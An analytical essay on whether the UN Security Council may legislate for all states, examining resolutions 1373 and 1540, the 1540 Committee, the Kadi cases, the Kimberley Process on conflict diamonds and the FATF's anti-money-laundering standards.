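Mirzaei Yengejeh's criticism that the Council's law-making resolutions are products of one permanent member's influence fits resolution 1373 better than resolution 1540. The United States started the process that led to 1540, but it had to accept a deletion China wanted and a committee it had at first resisted. Six other governments sponsored the text. The stronger criticism of 1540 is that five states settled most of the binding content before the rest could formally comment.

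### A temporary committee that became permanent in practice

The Council created the 1540 Committee for "no longer than two years", and Germany hoped that the committee and the resolution would have done their job by then. Instead, the Council extended the mandate by two years in April 2006, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, then by three years in 2008 and by ten in 2011. After two short extensions, the Council added another ten years in November 2022, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*. That mandate ends in 2032, 28 years after the Council created the committee.

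The committee spends much of its time on assistance. It matches states that need help with those offering it and supports voluntary action plans. In 2025 it took part in 26 training and outreach events. Resolution 2663 also requires it to report on its cooperation with the Council's two main counter-terrorism committees, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

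A Group of Experts, which the Council formalized in 2011, does much of the technical work, but its powers are narrow. According to the Stimson Center, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and they may not directly suggest how a state could best carry out the resolution. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, which could have given national officials some of the detail missing from the resolution, but the committee never produced one.

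Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight of them, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

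In 2004, France presented unanimous decision-making in the committee as states' best guarantee of fair treatment. The same rule now lets a single government block travel by the committee's experts.

The group is also understaffed. In 2025, the committee's chair called for its vacancies to be filled, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, but in March 2026 only six of the nine expert positions were filled.

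By then the committee had no chair either. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a package, so a dispute over one can delay the rest. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that in 2025 they did not agree until 29 May. In 2026 the main obstacle was the Iran sanctions committee. Britain, France and the United States consider those sanctions back in force and want the committee included. China and Russia say the sanctions ended in October 2025 and refuse to include it. The 1540 Committee deals with non-state actors and has no role in the Iran dispute.

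The members had still not agreed in August, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The underlying dispute remained unresolved on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

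Without a chair, the 1540 Committee has relied on whichever country holds the Council's monthly presidency. Britain submitted the committee's work programme for 2026, and the United States gave the committee's annual briefing in March. Security Council Report says presidents generally carry out only urgent tasks, whereas a chair is more likely to follow them up. The committee's next big task is a comprehensive review, due by December 2027, of how states have carried out the resolution. It adopted the review plan in December 2025, when it still had a chair.

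## Whether the Security Council may legislate for all states

In April 2004, while the Council was still negotiating resolution 1540, its president that month told reporters that the text was a first major step towards making laws for the rest of the UN's members. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) notes that Britain, which sponsored the resolution, denied that it was legislation and described it as a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. Part of this dispute is about terminology, and Ezra complains in a law review article that scholars often argue about the Council's "global legislation" without first defining the term.

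### What counts as legislation

Talmon (2005), in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of an article on the Council as a world legislature, treats general and abstract duties as the defining feature of legislation. Forcing governments to change their laws does not make a resolution legislative, because most trade sanctions do that too. Nor does affecting private individuals, because the Council has imposed travel bans and asset freezes on particular people since the 1990s.

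On a strict definition, a Chapter VII decision counts as legislation only if it imposes a duty on all states, names no country, group or conflict, and has no end date.

| Decision | Duty on all states | Named target or conflict | End date | Legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 661 (1990) | Stop trading with Iraq | Iraq | None | No |
| Resolution 827 (1993) | Cooperate with a new war crimes tribunal | The former Yugoslavia | None fixed | No |
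| Resolution 1390 (2002) | Freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates | Those groups | None | No, but close |
| Resolution 1422 (2002) | Do nothing that undercuts a shield for some peacekeepers | None | 12 months | Disputed |
| Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | Criminalize terrorist financing; keep weapons of mass destruction from private hands | None | None | Yes |

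As Talmon points out, resolution 1390 orders states to freeze assets in the same terms as resolution 1373. Resolution 1390 targets a named network, while resolution 1373 targets anybody who commits terrorist acts. Resolution 1390 is a close case because it has no link to any territory and the UN can keep adding "associates" to its list. But a UN committee decides who is on that list, so the resolution works more like an executive order than a statute.

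Resolution 1422 is harder to classify. The United States had not joined the International Criminal Court and did not want the court to prosecute its personnel on UN missions. The Council asked the court not to investigate or prosecute such personnel from non-member states for twelve months, and told UN members to take no action inconsistent with that request. Talmon counts the resolution and its renewal a year later as legislation because the text names no country or conflict, but it does not meet the strict definition because it expired.

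Hou also discusses resolutions on migrant smuggling under the heading of Council legislation. The main one, resolution 2240 of 2015, let states inspect suspect ships off Libya for a year. That permission was too brief and too local to count as legislation.

### The argument for the power

The case that the Council may legislate has four premises:

1. The Council decides what is a threat to the peace.
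2. A general danger, such as terrorism anywhere, can be such a threat.
3. The Council may respond with any measure short of force that the Charter does not forbid.
4. UN members agreed in advance to carry out its decisions.

If all four are true, the Council can answer a general danger with general duties for everyone.

Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and no court automatically reviews its decision. The Council has used this power broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak a threat to the peace, though in 2020 it called Covid-19 only "likely to endanger" peace (Musmeci 2023, *Taking Stock*).

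Critics answer that the Council's power to make decisions has limits. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Tadić case of 1995 that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. Several governments complained that resolution 1422 identified no threat, and Pakistan said in 2004 that the danger of weapons of mass destruction in private hands was not imminent. But most states accepted that terrorism and proliferation were urgent problems and disagreed about how to address them, so the premise that a threat existed is fairly safe for resolutions 1373 and 1540.

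**General dangers.** The international lawyer Matthew Happold thinks the Council's role is "essentially reactive", meaning that it responds to particular situations. Georges Abi-Saab, a Geneva law professor, made a similar distinction on the 2004 New York panel that Chesterman wrote up. He said the Council can make two armies respect a ceasefire line, but it cannot make that line the legal border if the border is contested.

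Talmon replies that the Council must be able to deal with abstract threats as well as specific ones, provided there is a "genuine link" between its measures and peace. The Charter's text supports this view. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", and Article 1 lists the prevention of threats among the UN's purposes, which would be hard to achieve if the Council had to wait for a particular incident.

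Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, and it introduces its list of them with the words "may include". The judges in Tadić read the list as examples, so they could uphold the creation of their own tribunal, which the article does not mention. Defenders of Council legislation say that the Council can impose general duties on states for the same reason.

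Happold objects that the Charter works like a constitution and gives each UN organ its own job. Article 13 gives the General Assembly the job of encouraging the development of international law. Defenders of Council legislation can correctly reply that the Assembly may only study and recommend, so the Council has not taken a law-making power from anyone, but this does not show that the Council has such a power. In 1945 the Charter's drafters voted down a Philippine proposal to let the Assembly make binding international law with the Council's approval, which suggests that they wanted no world legislature of any kind.

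The claim that the Security Council may legislate for all states is the weakest premise, and even people who like the results have doubts about it. Musmeci reports that Szasz found no law-making power for the Council in the Charter, but welcomed the new resolutions because ordinary treaty-making had fallen behind urgent needs. Eric Rosand defends the Council's authority and calls its approach innovative, but concedes that much of the case for it is pragmatic.

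Marschik argues that Council legislation overrides two principles of international law, that states choose which rules bind them and that they make those rules as legal equals. Nepal objected in 2004 that the Council wanted something "tantamount to a treaty by its fiat". The usual reply is that states consented in advance by joining the UN. But Article 25 obliges them to carry out Council decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", so it cannot give the Council the power to legislate if the rest of the Charter does not.

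A better reply is based on how states behaved afterwards. When a treaty's members consistently apply it in a certain way, their practice counts in interpreting it. The International Court of Justice relied on such practice in 1971 to hold that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto, although the words of Article 27 suggest otherwise.

Resolution 1373 does well on this test. Thirty-seven states spoke in a Council debate about it in January 2002, and according to Talmon none objected to the Council making law, not even Mexico, which had complained that the war crimes tribunals exceeded the Council's powers. Resolution 1540 does worse, since several governments denied that the Council had the authority to make law and others accepted such lawmaking only as an exception.

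Musmeci thinks the Charter's text gives the Council no power to legislate, but concludes that states have since accepted such a power, but only for counter-terrorism. Hinojosa Martínez also finds that the Council has a legislative capacity. Wang thinks that the Council misused its powers but that the resolutions still bind. On all three views, governments must therefore obey resolution 1373. The three disagree about what the Council may do next, and Musmeci's narrow answer fits the record best.

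### What the Kadi judgments showed

In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. The European Union copied the listing into its own law and froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that it could review the freeze only against the most basic rules of international law, because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision.

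The European Court of Justice reversed that judgment in September 2008. It held that EU courts must check EU laws against fundamental rights even when those laws carry out Security Council decisions, and that the freeze had violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. The EU kept him on its list after giving him a short summary of reasons. EU judges annulled that decision in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2013. By then the UN had removed him from its list. In December 2009, the Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

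Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* takes European rulings of this kind as support for the view that the Council has overreached. But in the 2008 judgment, the judges said they were reviewing an EU regulation and not the Council's resolution, which remained binding in international law.

Kadi's case was also about an ordinary sanction. Courts can more easily review freezes made under resolution 1373, because it lets governments choose whose assets to freeze. In December 2006, while its first Kadi ruling still stood, the EU's lower court annulled an EU freeze on the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. The EU had chosen that target itself, so it could not argue that the UN had left it no choice. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down a British order made under resolution 1373 because it allowed freezes on reasonable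 suspicion alone, which went beyond what the resolution required. Parliament restored the freezes by statute within weeks.

None of these judges decided whether the Council may legislate. Their rulings protected people from careless enforcement where courts are strong enough to overrule the government on security, but offer little to suspects in countries without such courts.

### The objection from fairness

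Even if the Council has the power to legislate, using it may be unfair. Chapter VII decisions bind the five permanent members too, but each of them can veto any duty it dislikes. The Council can therefore adopt only rules that all five are willing to accept, while the other 188 UN members have no veto. A permanent member can also veto any later finding that it broke the rules.

José Alvarez, an American law professor, discusses Council legislation as "hegemonic international law". Resolution 1422 is probably the clearest example. Weeks before the vote, the United States had vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its personnel protected from the International Criminal Court. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter, but none of them had a seat on the Council.

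Defenders point out that the five permanent members cannot act alone, because they need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members. Seven elected members voting together can also block any resolution. This limits the permanent members' power, but elected members serve only two years, and some depend heavily on a permanent member's aid or protection. The New York panel doubted that enlarging the Council to twenty-four members would make it a more legitimate lawmaker.

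The panel listed other checks on the Council. The Assembly can censure it, limit its budget or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and states can refuse to comply. In 1998, the Organization of African Unity declared that its members would stop applying the Council's sanctions on Libya. The Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Chesterman concludes that the world may have to accept "legislation by the few, but only with the ongoing consent of the many".

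### Proposed remedies

Thomas Franck suggested a modest change to the Council's rules of procedure that would require consultation whenever it adopts a general resolution, with regional groups speaking for their members to save time. Talmon would rely on Article 31 of the Charter, which lets a state outside the Council join a discussion that specially affects it, though without a vote. Consultation is only useful before the text is fixed, but Musmeci notes that for the foreign-fighter resolutions, states gave their views at the big public meetings after the Council had voted, while the real negotiations took place in private.

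Other proposals would restrict what the Council may do. Under subsidiarity, it could legislate only where states and treaties could not do the job as well. Under proportionality, it would have to fit each duty to the danger. Both limits are sensible, but the Council would judge its own compliance. Musmeci and Rosand also propose that it set goals and leave the methods to governments. Recently the Council has instead prescribed methods, as in its detailed rules on passenger data.

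Time limits look more promising because a resolution's supporters have to find nine votes again when it expires. Repealing a resolution with no end date takes nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member can keep the duty in force indefinitely. The Council adopted resolution 1422 unanimously in 2002 and renewed it in 2003 with three abstentions, but in 2004 the United States withdrew its request for another year because it lacked support.

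The drawback is that parliaments will not want to build an export-licensing system for a duty that may soon lapse. A term of five or ten years, or one that ends when a treaty on the same subject enters into force, would mostly solve this problem.

### Has the Council stopped legislating?

Wang argues that the Council learned restraint from the reaction to resolution 1540, but Musmeci, who looks at much the same period, finds a revival of Council legislation that states welcomed.

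Musmeci relies on four resolutions, all adopted unanimously between 2014 and 2019. More than 100 states backed resolution 2178 on foreign fighters. Resolution 2396 had 66 sponsors, and resolution 2462 on terrorist financing had 69. Musmeci finds almost no complaints in the debates, though Syria said nobody had consulted it on resolution 2170, and Egypt objected that resolution 2396 imposed "new and costly obligations on all States".

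The count is a little high, since resolution 2170 was aimed at the Islamic State and other named groups. The praise for these resolutions also deserves some skepticism. Musmeci suggests that some governments like them because a vague duty to fight terrorism helps them crack down on dissent at home. Compliance also lagged behind the praise. In 2019, UN monitors found only 65 states generally compliant with the passenger-data rules.

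Wang's evidence comes mostly from other subjects. The Council did not pass a resolution on Covid-19 until July 2020, and then it called for a ceasefire but created no general duties. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, while Washington was accusing Moscow of developing such a weapon. A rival Russian draft failed the next month with seven votes in favour and seven against.

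Musmeci is right about terrorism, but Wang is right about nearly every other subject, and Musmeci more or less agrees, noting that states are less willing to support general resolutions on other topics. Wang's explanation is more doubtful. The space drafts failed because the United States and Russia distrust each other, and they would have failed even if no state had objected to resolution 1540. Wang also blames the changed political landscape, which seems the better explanation. Either way, a government that wanted the Council to impose general duties on a new subject, such as AI, could not count on the support states gave the foreign-fighter resolutions.

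## Endorsement without legal force: the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds

The Security Council first tried binding sanctions on diamonds. In June 1998 it banned imports from the parts of Angola that the rebel group UNITA controlled. In March 2000 a UN expert panel described how UNITA got around these sanctions, according to the United Nations University case study *Kimberley Process (2000–present)*. In July 2000 the Council banned rough diamonds from Sierra Leone unless the government there had certified them. Rebels could also carry stones across a border and sell them as a neighbouring country's. Bangladesh complained about this in the debate covered by the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures to Weaken Link* (2000), arguing that even watertight certificates from one country mattered little.

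Southern Africa's peaceful diamond producers feared a consumer boycott. South Africa told the General Assembly that conflict diamonds made up only about 4 per cent of the world market, though a figure quoted there in 2003 was as high as 20 per cent. Even if the share was only 4 per cent, television pictures of people whose limbs rebels had cut off could ruin the whole trade. Botswana's delegate told the United Nations in 2003 that diamonds brought the country 80 per cent of its export earnings and more than half of its public revenue. In May 2000 South Africa called producers, traders and campaigners to a meeting in the mining town of Kimberley.

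### What each UN act added

The UN General Assembly first endorsed the certification scheme before it had been created. In resolution 55/56, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2001), governments said they wanted simple international certification based on national certificates that met agreed minimum standards, with the widest possible participation. By March 2002, the participants had detailed proposals but had not settled who could take part or whether the plan was compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2002). Ministers adopted the scheme at Interlaken, Switzerland, that November, and it began on 1 January 2003.

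| Act | Main wording | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution 55/56, December 2000 | "Expresses the need" for measures; "encourages" a larger membership | A definition, an outline of the scheme and a deadline for a progress report |
| Assembly resolution 56/263, March 2002 | "Urges" participants to finish the scheme and states to take part | Pressure to start on time |
| Council resolution 1459, January 2003 | "Strongly supports" the scheme; "urges" all states to take part | Approval from the body that had imposed the diamond sanctions |
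| Assembly resolution 57/302, April 2003 | "Strongly supports" the scheme; "welcomes" its launch | Approval from the whole UN membership |
| WTO waiver, May 2003 | Suspends certain trade rules | Legal cover for refusing outsiders' diamonds |

None of the four UN resolutions obliged any state to join. UNU-CPR explains this by saying that the Security Council has no mandate to set up universal trade rules, which made the General Assembly the better place. That is hard to reconcile with resolution 1540, in which the Council, only fifteen months after endorsing the diamond scheme, ordered every state to control exports of weapons-related goods. The participants may not have needed an order, because they already included nearly all the countries that mattered to the trade.

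Only the WTO waiver changed anyone's legal rights. WTO members must generally offer all trading partners the same conditions, so a country that accepts Botswana's diamonds and refuses those from a country outside the scheme may be breaking the rules. The waiver covers WTO members that take part in the scheme and any others that announce they want to, according to an Associated Press story carried by the trade magazine JCK. It is temporary, and the WTO's General Council had another extension on its agenda in December 2024 (Global Affairs Canada, *Statements of Canada*, 2024).

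The Council later took the scheme into account in its own sanctions. In April 2014 it ended its ban on diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, citing the country's progress in carrying out the scheme, as *Rough diamonds*, a page by the Antwerp trade body AWDC, notes.

### One parcel's journey

The scheme's text is a set of recommendations about what each participant "should" do. It becomes law only when governments enact it, as the EU did in 2002 with *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002*, which reprints the scheme as an annex.

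Suppose a miner in Sierra Leone sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a dealer. The Kimberley Process requires the government to have "internal controls" that keep conflict diamonds out of the parcel, but its detailed advice on how to run them is optional. The exporter brings the parcel to a government office, where officials issue a numbered, forgery-resistant certificate stating its weight and value. The diamonds travel in a tamper-resistant container.

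When the parcel reaches Antwerp, Belgian officials check the certificate and the seals. EU law lets them open every container or select some based on risk. If everything matches, they confirm the certificate within ten working days; otherwise, they detain the shipment. The importing country also sends the exporting country a confirmation with the certificate number, the number of parcels and the weight in carats.

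Both governments then add the parcel to their trade statistics, which they share with the other participants. These statistics can reveal fraud that the certificates do not show. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo from its list of participants after a review mission found that the country could not explain where its large diamond exports came from. The country returned in 2007.

The scheme is weakest near the mine. A certificate covers a parcel, not individual stones, so a dealer who slips rebel diamonds into a legal parcel before export can get a genuine certificate for all of them. A trader in Antwerp may later combine stones from several countries and re-export them as a parcel "of mixed origin". The scheme does not cover cut and polished stones. Under the industry's own voluntary system, sellers guarantee on each invoice that the diamonds are not conflict diamonds.

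### Why outsiders had a reason to join

Participants must not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. This rule was powerful from the start because the founding participants included big producers, such as Botswana, Russia and South Africa, and the main buyers, including the European Community, India, Israel and the United States. Mining countries that stayed out would have had almost no legal buyers, and cutting centres almost no suppliers.

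UNU-CPR cites an estimate that the scheme now covers more than 99 per cent of the world's rough diamond trade. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds go through Indian cutting and polishing workshops. Losing access to India alone would therefore be a disaster for most producers.

The 60 participants represent 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). That is fewer than half of the UN's members, but the scheme covers nearly all of the trade it regulates. For diamonds this is probably enough, since a country that doesn't mine, trade or cut them has little to regulate. The ban explains the growth in membership better than the UN's encouragement does, although the Assembly's early insistence on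 wide participation helped bring in the buyers.

### Review visits and the consensus rule

In March 2002, Canada listed verification among the points still to settle, and Botswana wanted "a credible international monitoring structure". The participants created a milder arrangement, in which each reports on itself every year. Under a system agreed in October 2003, teams of foreign officials, industry representatives and campaigners also make review visits, but only with the host government's consent. Participants submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, and the monitoring group finished six review visit reports in 2026.

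Participants make decisions by consensus, usually at a yearly plenary meeting, so any participating government can block a decision. Companies and campaign groups attend as observers, who can argue but have no veto. The consensus rule made it easier for governments to join in 2003, because none risked being outvoted, but it also let a government accused of wrongdoing help decide how to respond.

### Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and Russia

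In late 2008, Zimbabwean soldiers took over the Marange diamond fields from small-scale miners and killed more than 200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. Because the soldiers worked for the government, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition. In November 2009, the participants restricted exports from Marange on the narrower ground that Zimbabwe was failing to meet the scheme's minimum standards.

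They then disagreed about when to lift the restrictions. In March 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cleared the exports on his own authority. Rukuni (2011) reported in *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* that the United States responded by threatening companies and countries that bought the stones, because a state firm under American sanctions was a partner in the mines. The participants agreed to let the exports resume that November.

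Global Witness, a campaign group whose investigations had helped create the scheme, left the next month, saying the scheme had failed over Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. IMPACT, a Canadian group that had also been involved from the start, left in December 2017, saying the certificates gave consumers false confidence. Other campaign groups stayed on as observers. The departures deserve some weight because both groups had spent years trying to make the scheme work from inside.

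The Central African Republic was the kind of case the scheme's founders had in mind. Rebels seized power there in March 2013, and the scheme suspended the country's diamond exports in May. It later let some areas resume exports, and in November 2024 it lifted the rest of the embargo. Most of the room stood up and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. The scheme then no longer classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds. But the International Crisis Group had reported a month earlier that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas.

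Russia, which produces nearly a third of the world's diamonds, has been the hardest case. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine and its allies wanted the participants to discuss how diamond revenue was helping to pay for the war. Russia refused to support even a communiqué acknowledging Ukraine's request, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. In 2024 it again used the consensus rule to block discussion, according to the *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai*.

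By then the EU, in coordination with the G7, had already banned Russian diamonds outside the scheme because Russia kept objecting to any discussion within it, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024). In April 2024 Russia accused Western countries of sabotaging cooperation for "their own geopolitical interests", in a speech quoted in Africanews' *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts to eliminate blood diamonds trade* (2024). Both sides had a point. The Western governments could not get the issue discussed inside the scheme, but their ban, in effect a return to rule-making by a smaller group of rich buyers, weakened the idea that a Kimberley certificate is enough to sell a diamond anywhere.

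### A definition that covers only rebels

The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. The definition does not cover a government's diamonds, even if the government uses the money from them to invade a neighbour or shoot miners.

The Assembly had considered a wider definition. The preamble to resolution 55/56 also recognizes a need to deal with diamonds from territory occupied by another country's army. France argued in the debate that these were conflict diamonds too, referring to the foreign troops then in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The scheme's drafters kept only the part about rebels. Even the French definition would not cover most of what Ukraine objects to, because Russia mines its diamonds in its own territory.

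The United States proposed a broader definition of conflict diamonds when it chaired the scheme in 2012. A three-year reform effort failed in New Delhi in 2019, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. In May 2025, during another reform cycle, African producers proposed wording that the World Diamond Council, the industry's representative body, said had broad support.

That wording failed at the Dubai plenary in November 2025. Western governments wanted the definition to include armed forces acting for a state, while many African producers said this would politicize the scheme and undermine sovereignty. The World Diamond Council blamed a small number of participants (Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*), but the coalition of campaign groups inside the scheme said the vetoes came from all sides.

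The industry pushed again for a new definition of conflict diamonds at the 2026 plenary in New Delhi. Its president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told delegates on 30 November that they needed only "a decision on two words". The meeting ended on 4 December without that decision, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. Participants did agree on four administrative matters, including a budget for the secretariat and a future chair. Ghana will chair the process in 2027, with the dispute still unresolved.

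The African producers' worry is reasonable. If the definition covered state forces, participants would have to judge one another's armies, and large importers could use the scheme's trade ban against poor exporters. But under the present definition, a buyer learns very little from a certificate about whether soldiers killed anyone at the mine.

The General Assembly may offer a way around the deadlock. The scheme's definition refers to diamonds "as understood and recognised" in resolution 55/56 "or in other similar UNGA resolutions which may be adopted in future". On its face, this wording would let the Assembly widen the definition by passing a new resolution, which does not require consensus. In March 2025 the Assembly voted 144 to 2 to keep four paragraphs on development in its diamond resolution after the United States tried to remove them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly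 Commemorates Slave Trade Remembrance, Adopts Resolutions on Conflict Diamonds*.

In practice, though, diplomats have based the Assembly's text on the communiqué from the scheme's own plenary, so a disagreement in one body carries over into the other. When the Assembly adopted its latest diamond resolution without a vote in April 2026, the EU complained that the definition of conflict diamonds "remains very narrow" (EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026)). Forcing through a wider definition by vote might also drive producers out of the scheme.

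### Did the scheme reduce money for wars?

The two wars that did most to inspire the scheme ended before participants issued its first certificates in January 2003, so it cannot have ended either one. Sierra Leone's government declared its war over in January 2002, after British troops and a large UN peacekeeping force had intervened. Angolan soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and the group signed a ceasefire in April.

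Earlier controls may have helped a little. Sierra Leone began issuing its own certificates in 2000, and the Security Council noted the next year that more diamonds were passing through government hands, according to UN News' *Security Council votes to continue ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone* (2002). The country's official diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to more than $120 million in 2004. Peace also gave the government back its diamond fields, so comparing the two years can't show how much of the increase came from certification, which often gets the credit.

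The Central African Republic is a better test, because the rebellion there began after the scheme was already running. A UN expert panel estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country since its suspension from the scheme. Official exports were more than 350,000 carats in 2012, the last full year before the suspension. The suspension may therefore have reduced the trade substantially without stopping it, although fighting also disrupted mining. Ordinary miners as well as armed groups bore the losses.

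The scheme has probably made smuggled stones harder to sell and given governments better records and more tax revenue. The evidence that it has shortened or prevented a war is much weaker. The absence of officially recognized conflict diamonds since 2024 is not good evidence of this either, because it depends partly on a definition that excludes diamonds used to finance governments.

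## Universal reach through market pressure: the FATF recommendations

The Kimberley Process could shut a country out of the trade in one commodity. Exclusion from international banking is a much bigger threat, since almost every economy has to pay for imports and receive money from abroad. The FATF was already threatening countries with such exclusion five years before the Security Council endorsed its standards.

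The FATF began in July 1989 with sixteen members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. Their first aim was to keep drug money out of banks. Within a year they had agreed on the Forty Recommendations, according to the FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). They recommended that governments make money laundering a crime and have banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In 1991 the members began monitoring one another.

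On 30 October 2001, a month after resolution 1373, the FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, as the IMF handbook notes. It added a ninth, on cash couriers, in 2004. In 2012 the members merged all the recommendations into a new set of forty and added rules on the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

### How non-members came to apply the standards

The FATF has admitted new members slowly. Indonesia became the fortieth in 2023, and two of the forty are regional organizations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The FATF reached other governments through regional bodies. The first, for the Caribbean, began in the early 1990s, and there are now nine. A government that joins one promises to apply the FATF's recommendations and to let foreign experts evaluate how well it does so. By 2019 the FATF and the regional bodies together covered 205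 jurisdictions, so more than 160 were applying standards without a seat in the body that writes them.

The members agree on the text by consensus at plenary meetings, not by formal vote. The regional bodies are associate members, so their delegates can attend and speak, but only full members decide. Consensus seems to be looser than in the Kimberley Process. By most press accounts, Turkey was the last member opposing the listing of Pakistan in February 2018, and it could not stop it.

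Non-members have recently had more chances to be heard. Jamaica and Nigeria attend as guests in their own right, and in June 2026 the chairs of the regional bodies began meeting in a new, purely advisory Global Strategy Group, according to FATF (2026).

The IMF and the World Bank, which have almost universal membership, also took up the standards. In 2002 they agreed to a one-year trial in which their staff would assess countries against the FATF's recommendations. Many of their member countries thought the FATF's blacklist was coercive, so the two institutions made the trial conditional on the FATF holding off from new rounds of blacklisting while it ran. In 2004 they made the assessments a permanent part of their work, which mattered to any government that might one day need a loan.

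### What the UN added

When the Security Council endorsed the recommendations in July 2005, eight of the regional bodies already existed and IMF staff were already assessing countries. The UN therefore cannot have created the FATF's reach, though its support added legitimacy.

Resolution 1617, which the Council adopted in a two-minute meeting, was mainly about sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Its paragraph on the FATF was non-binding, and the Council planned no follow-up to it. The reporting checklist that the United Nations reprints with the resolution has up to six questions about each person or company under sanctions, such as whether the state has frozen any assets, but none about the FATF's recommendations.

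Resolution 2462, which the Council adopted in March 2019, went further on one point.

| Resolution | Verb | What states are to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1617 (2005) | Decides | Freeze the assets of Al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates |
| 1617 (2005) | Strongly urges | Implement the FATF's Forty Recommendations and nine Special Recommendations |
| 2462 (2019) | Strongly urges | Implement the FATF's revised Forty Recommendations |
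| 2462 (2019) | Decides | Make it a serious crime to fund terrorist organizations or individual terrorists |
| 2462 (2019) | Demands | Keep counter-terrorism measures within international law, including human rights law |

The new binding duty came from the FATF. In October 2001 its members asked every country to "criminalise the financing of terrorism, terrorist acts and terrorist organisations", in the wording of the Norwegian government's *Special Recommendations (SR) on Terrorist Financing*. They later specified that this applied even when nobody could link the money to a particular attack. The Council drew attention to that rule in resolution 2253 of 2015 and made it binding in resolution 2462 of 2019. Resolution 1373 had required states to forbid giving money to terrorists for any purpose, and resolution 2462 also required them to treat it as a serious crime.

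Marshall Billingslea, an American Treasury official and then the FATF's president, wrote that the members had "secured as binding international law" the principle that all types of terrorist financing must be crimes. He was right, but that principle is only part of one of the forty recommendations. On the day of the vote, FATF (2019) said that the resolution "urges" countries to implement the recommendations as a whole. Neither resolution requires states to make banks identify their customers, which is the part of the FATF's work that most people encounter.

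The Council also copied the principle into its order instead of naming the FATF text, so if the FATF changes that recommendation, the UN duty stays the same until the Council adopts another resolution.

### How the FATF enforces UN decisions

The FATF in turn supports the Security Council, because its standards require states to carry out Council decisions. Under the first Special Recommendation, countries were to implement resolution 1373 immediately. Today Recommendation 6 covers UN sanctions on terrorists, and Recommendation 7 covers those against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

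FATF members revise their recommendations when the Security Council acts. After resolution 2178, they added a duty to criminalize paying for foreign fighters' travel, and in 2017 they updated the rules on proliferation sanctions, according to the list of amendments in FATF (2012). In June 2026, they rewrote Recommendation 6 to include the Council's exemption for humanitarian aid, about three and a half years after the Council first adopted it.

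This gives some UN duties a penalty they otherwise lack. The Council makes a duty binding, FATF evaluators grade states on it, and a state with bad enough grades risks a listing. Brazil's case suggests how much difference that can make. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Calling upon Member States to Combat, Criminalize* (2019), Brazil's ambassador said in the debate on resolution 2462 that the country had passed a law two weeks earlier to carry out UN terrorism sanctions without delay, which brought it into line with the FATF's standards. By then Brazil had been under a binding duty to freeze terrorists' assets for more than seventeen years. The new pressure came from the FATF, which had spent about three years publicly criticizing gaps in Brazil's laws and had raised the question of its membership.

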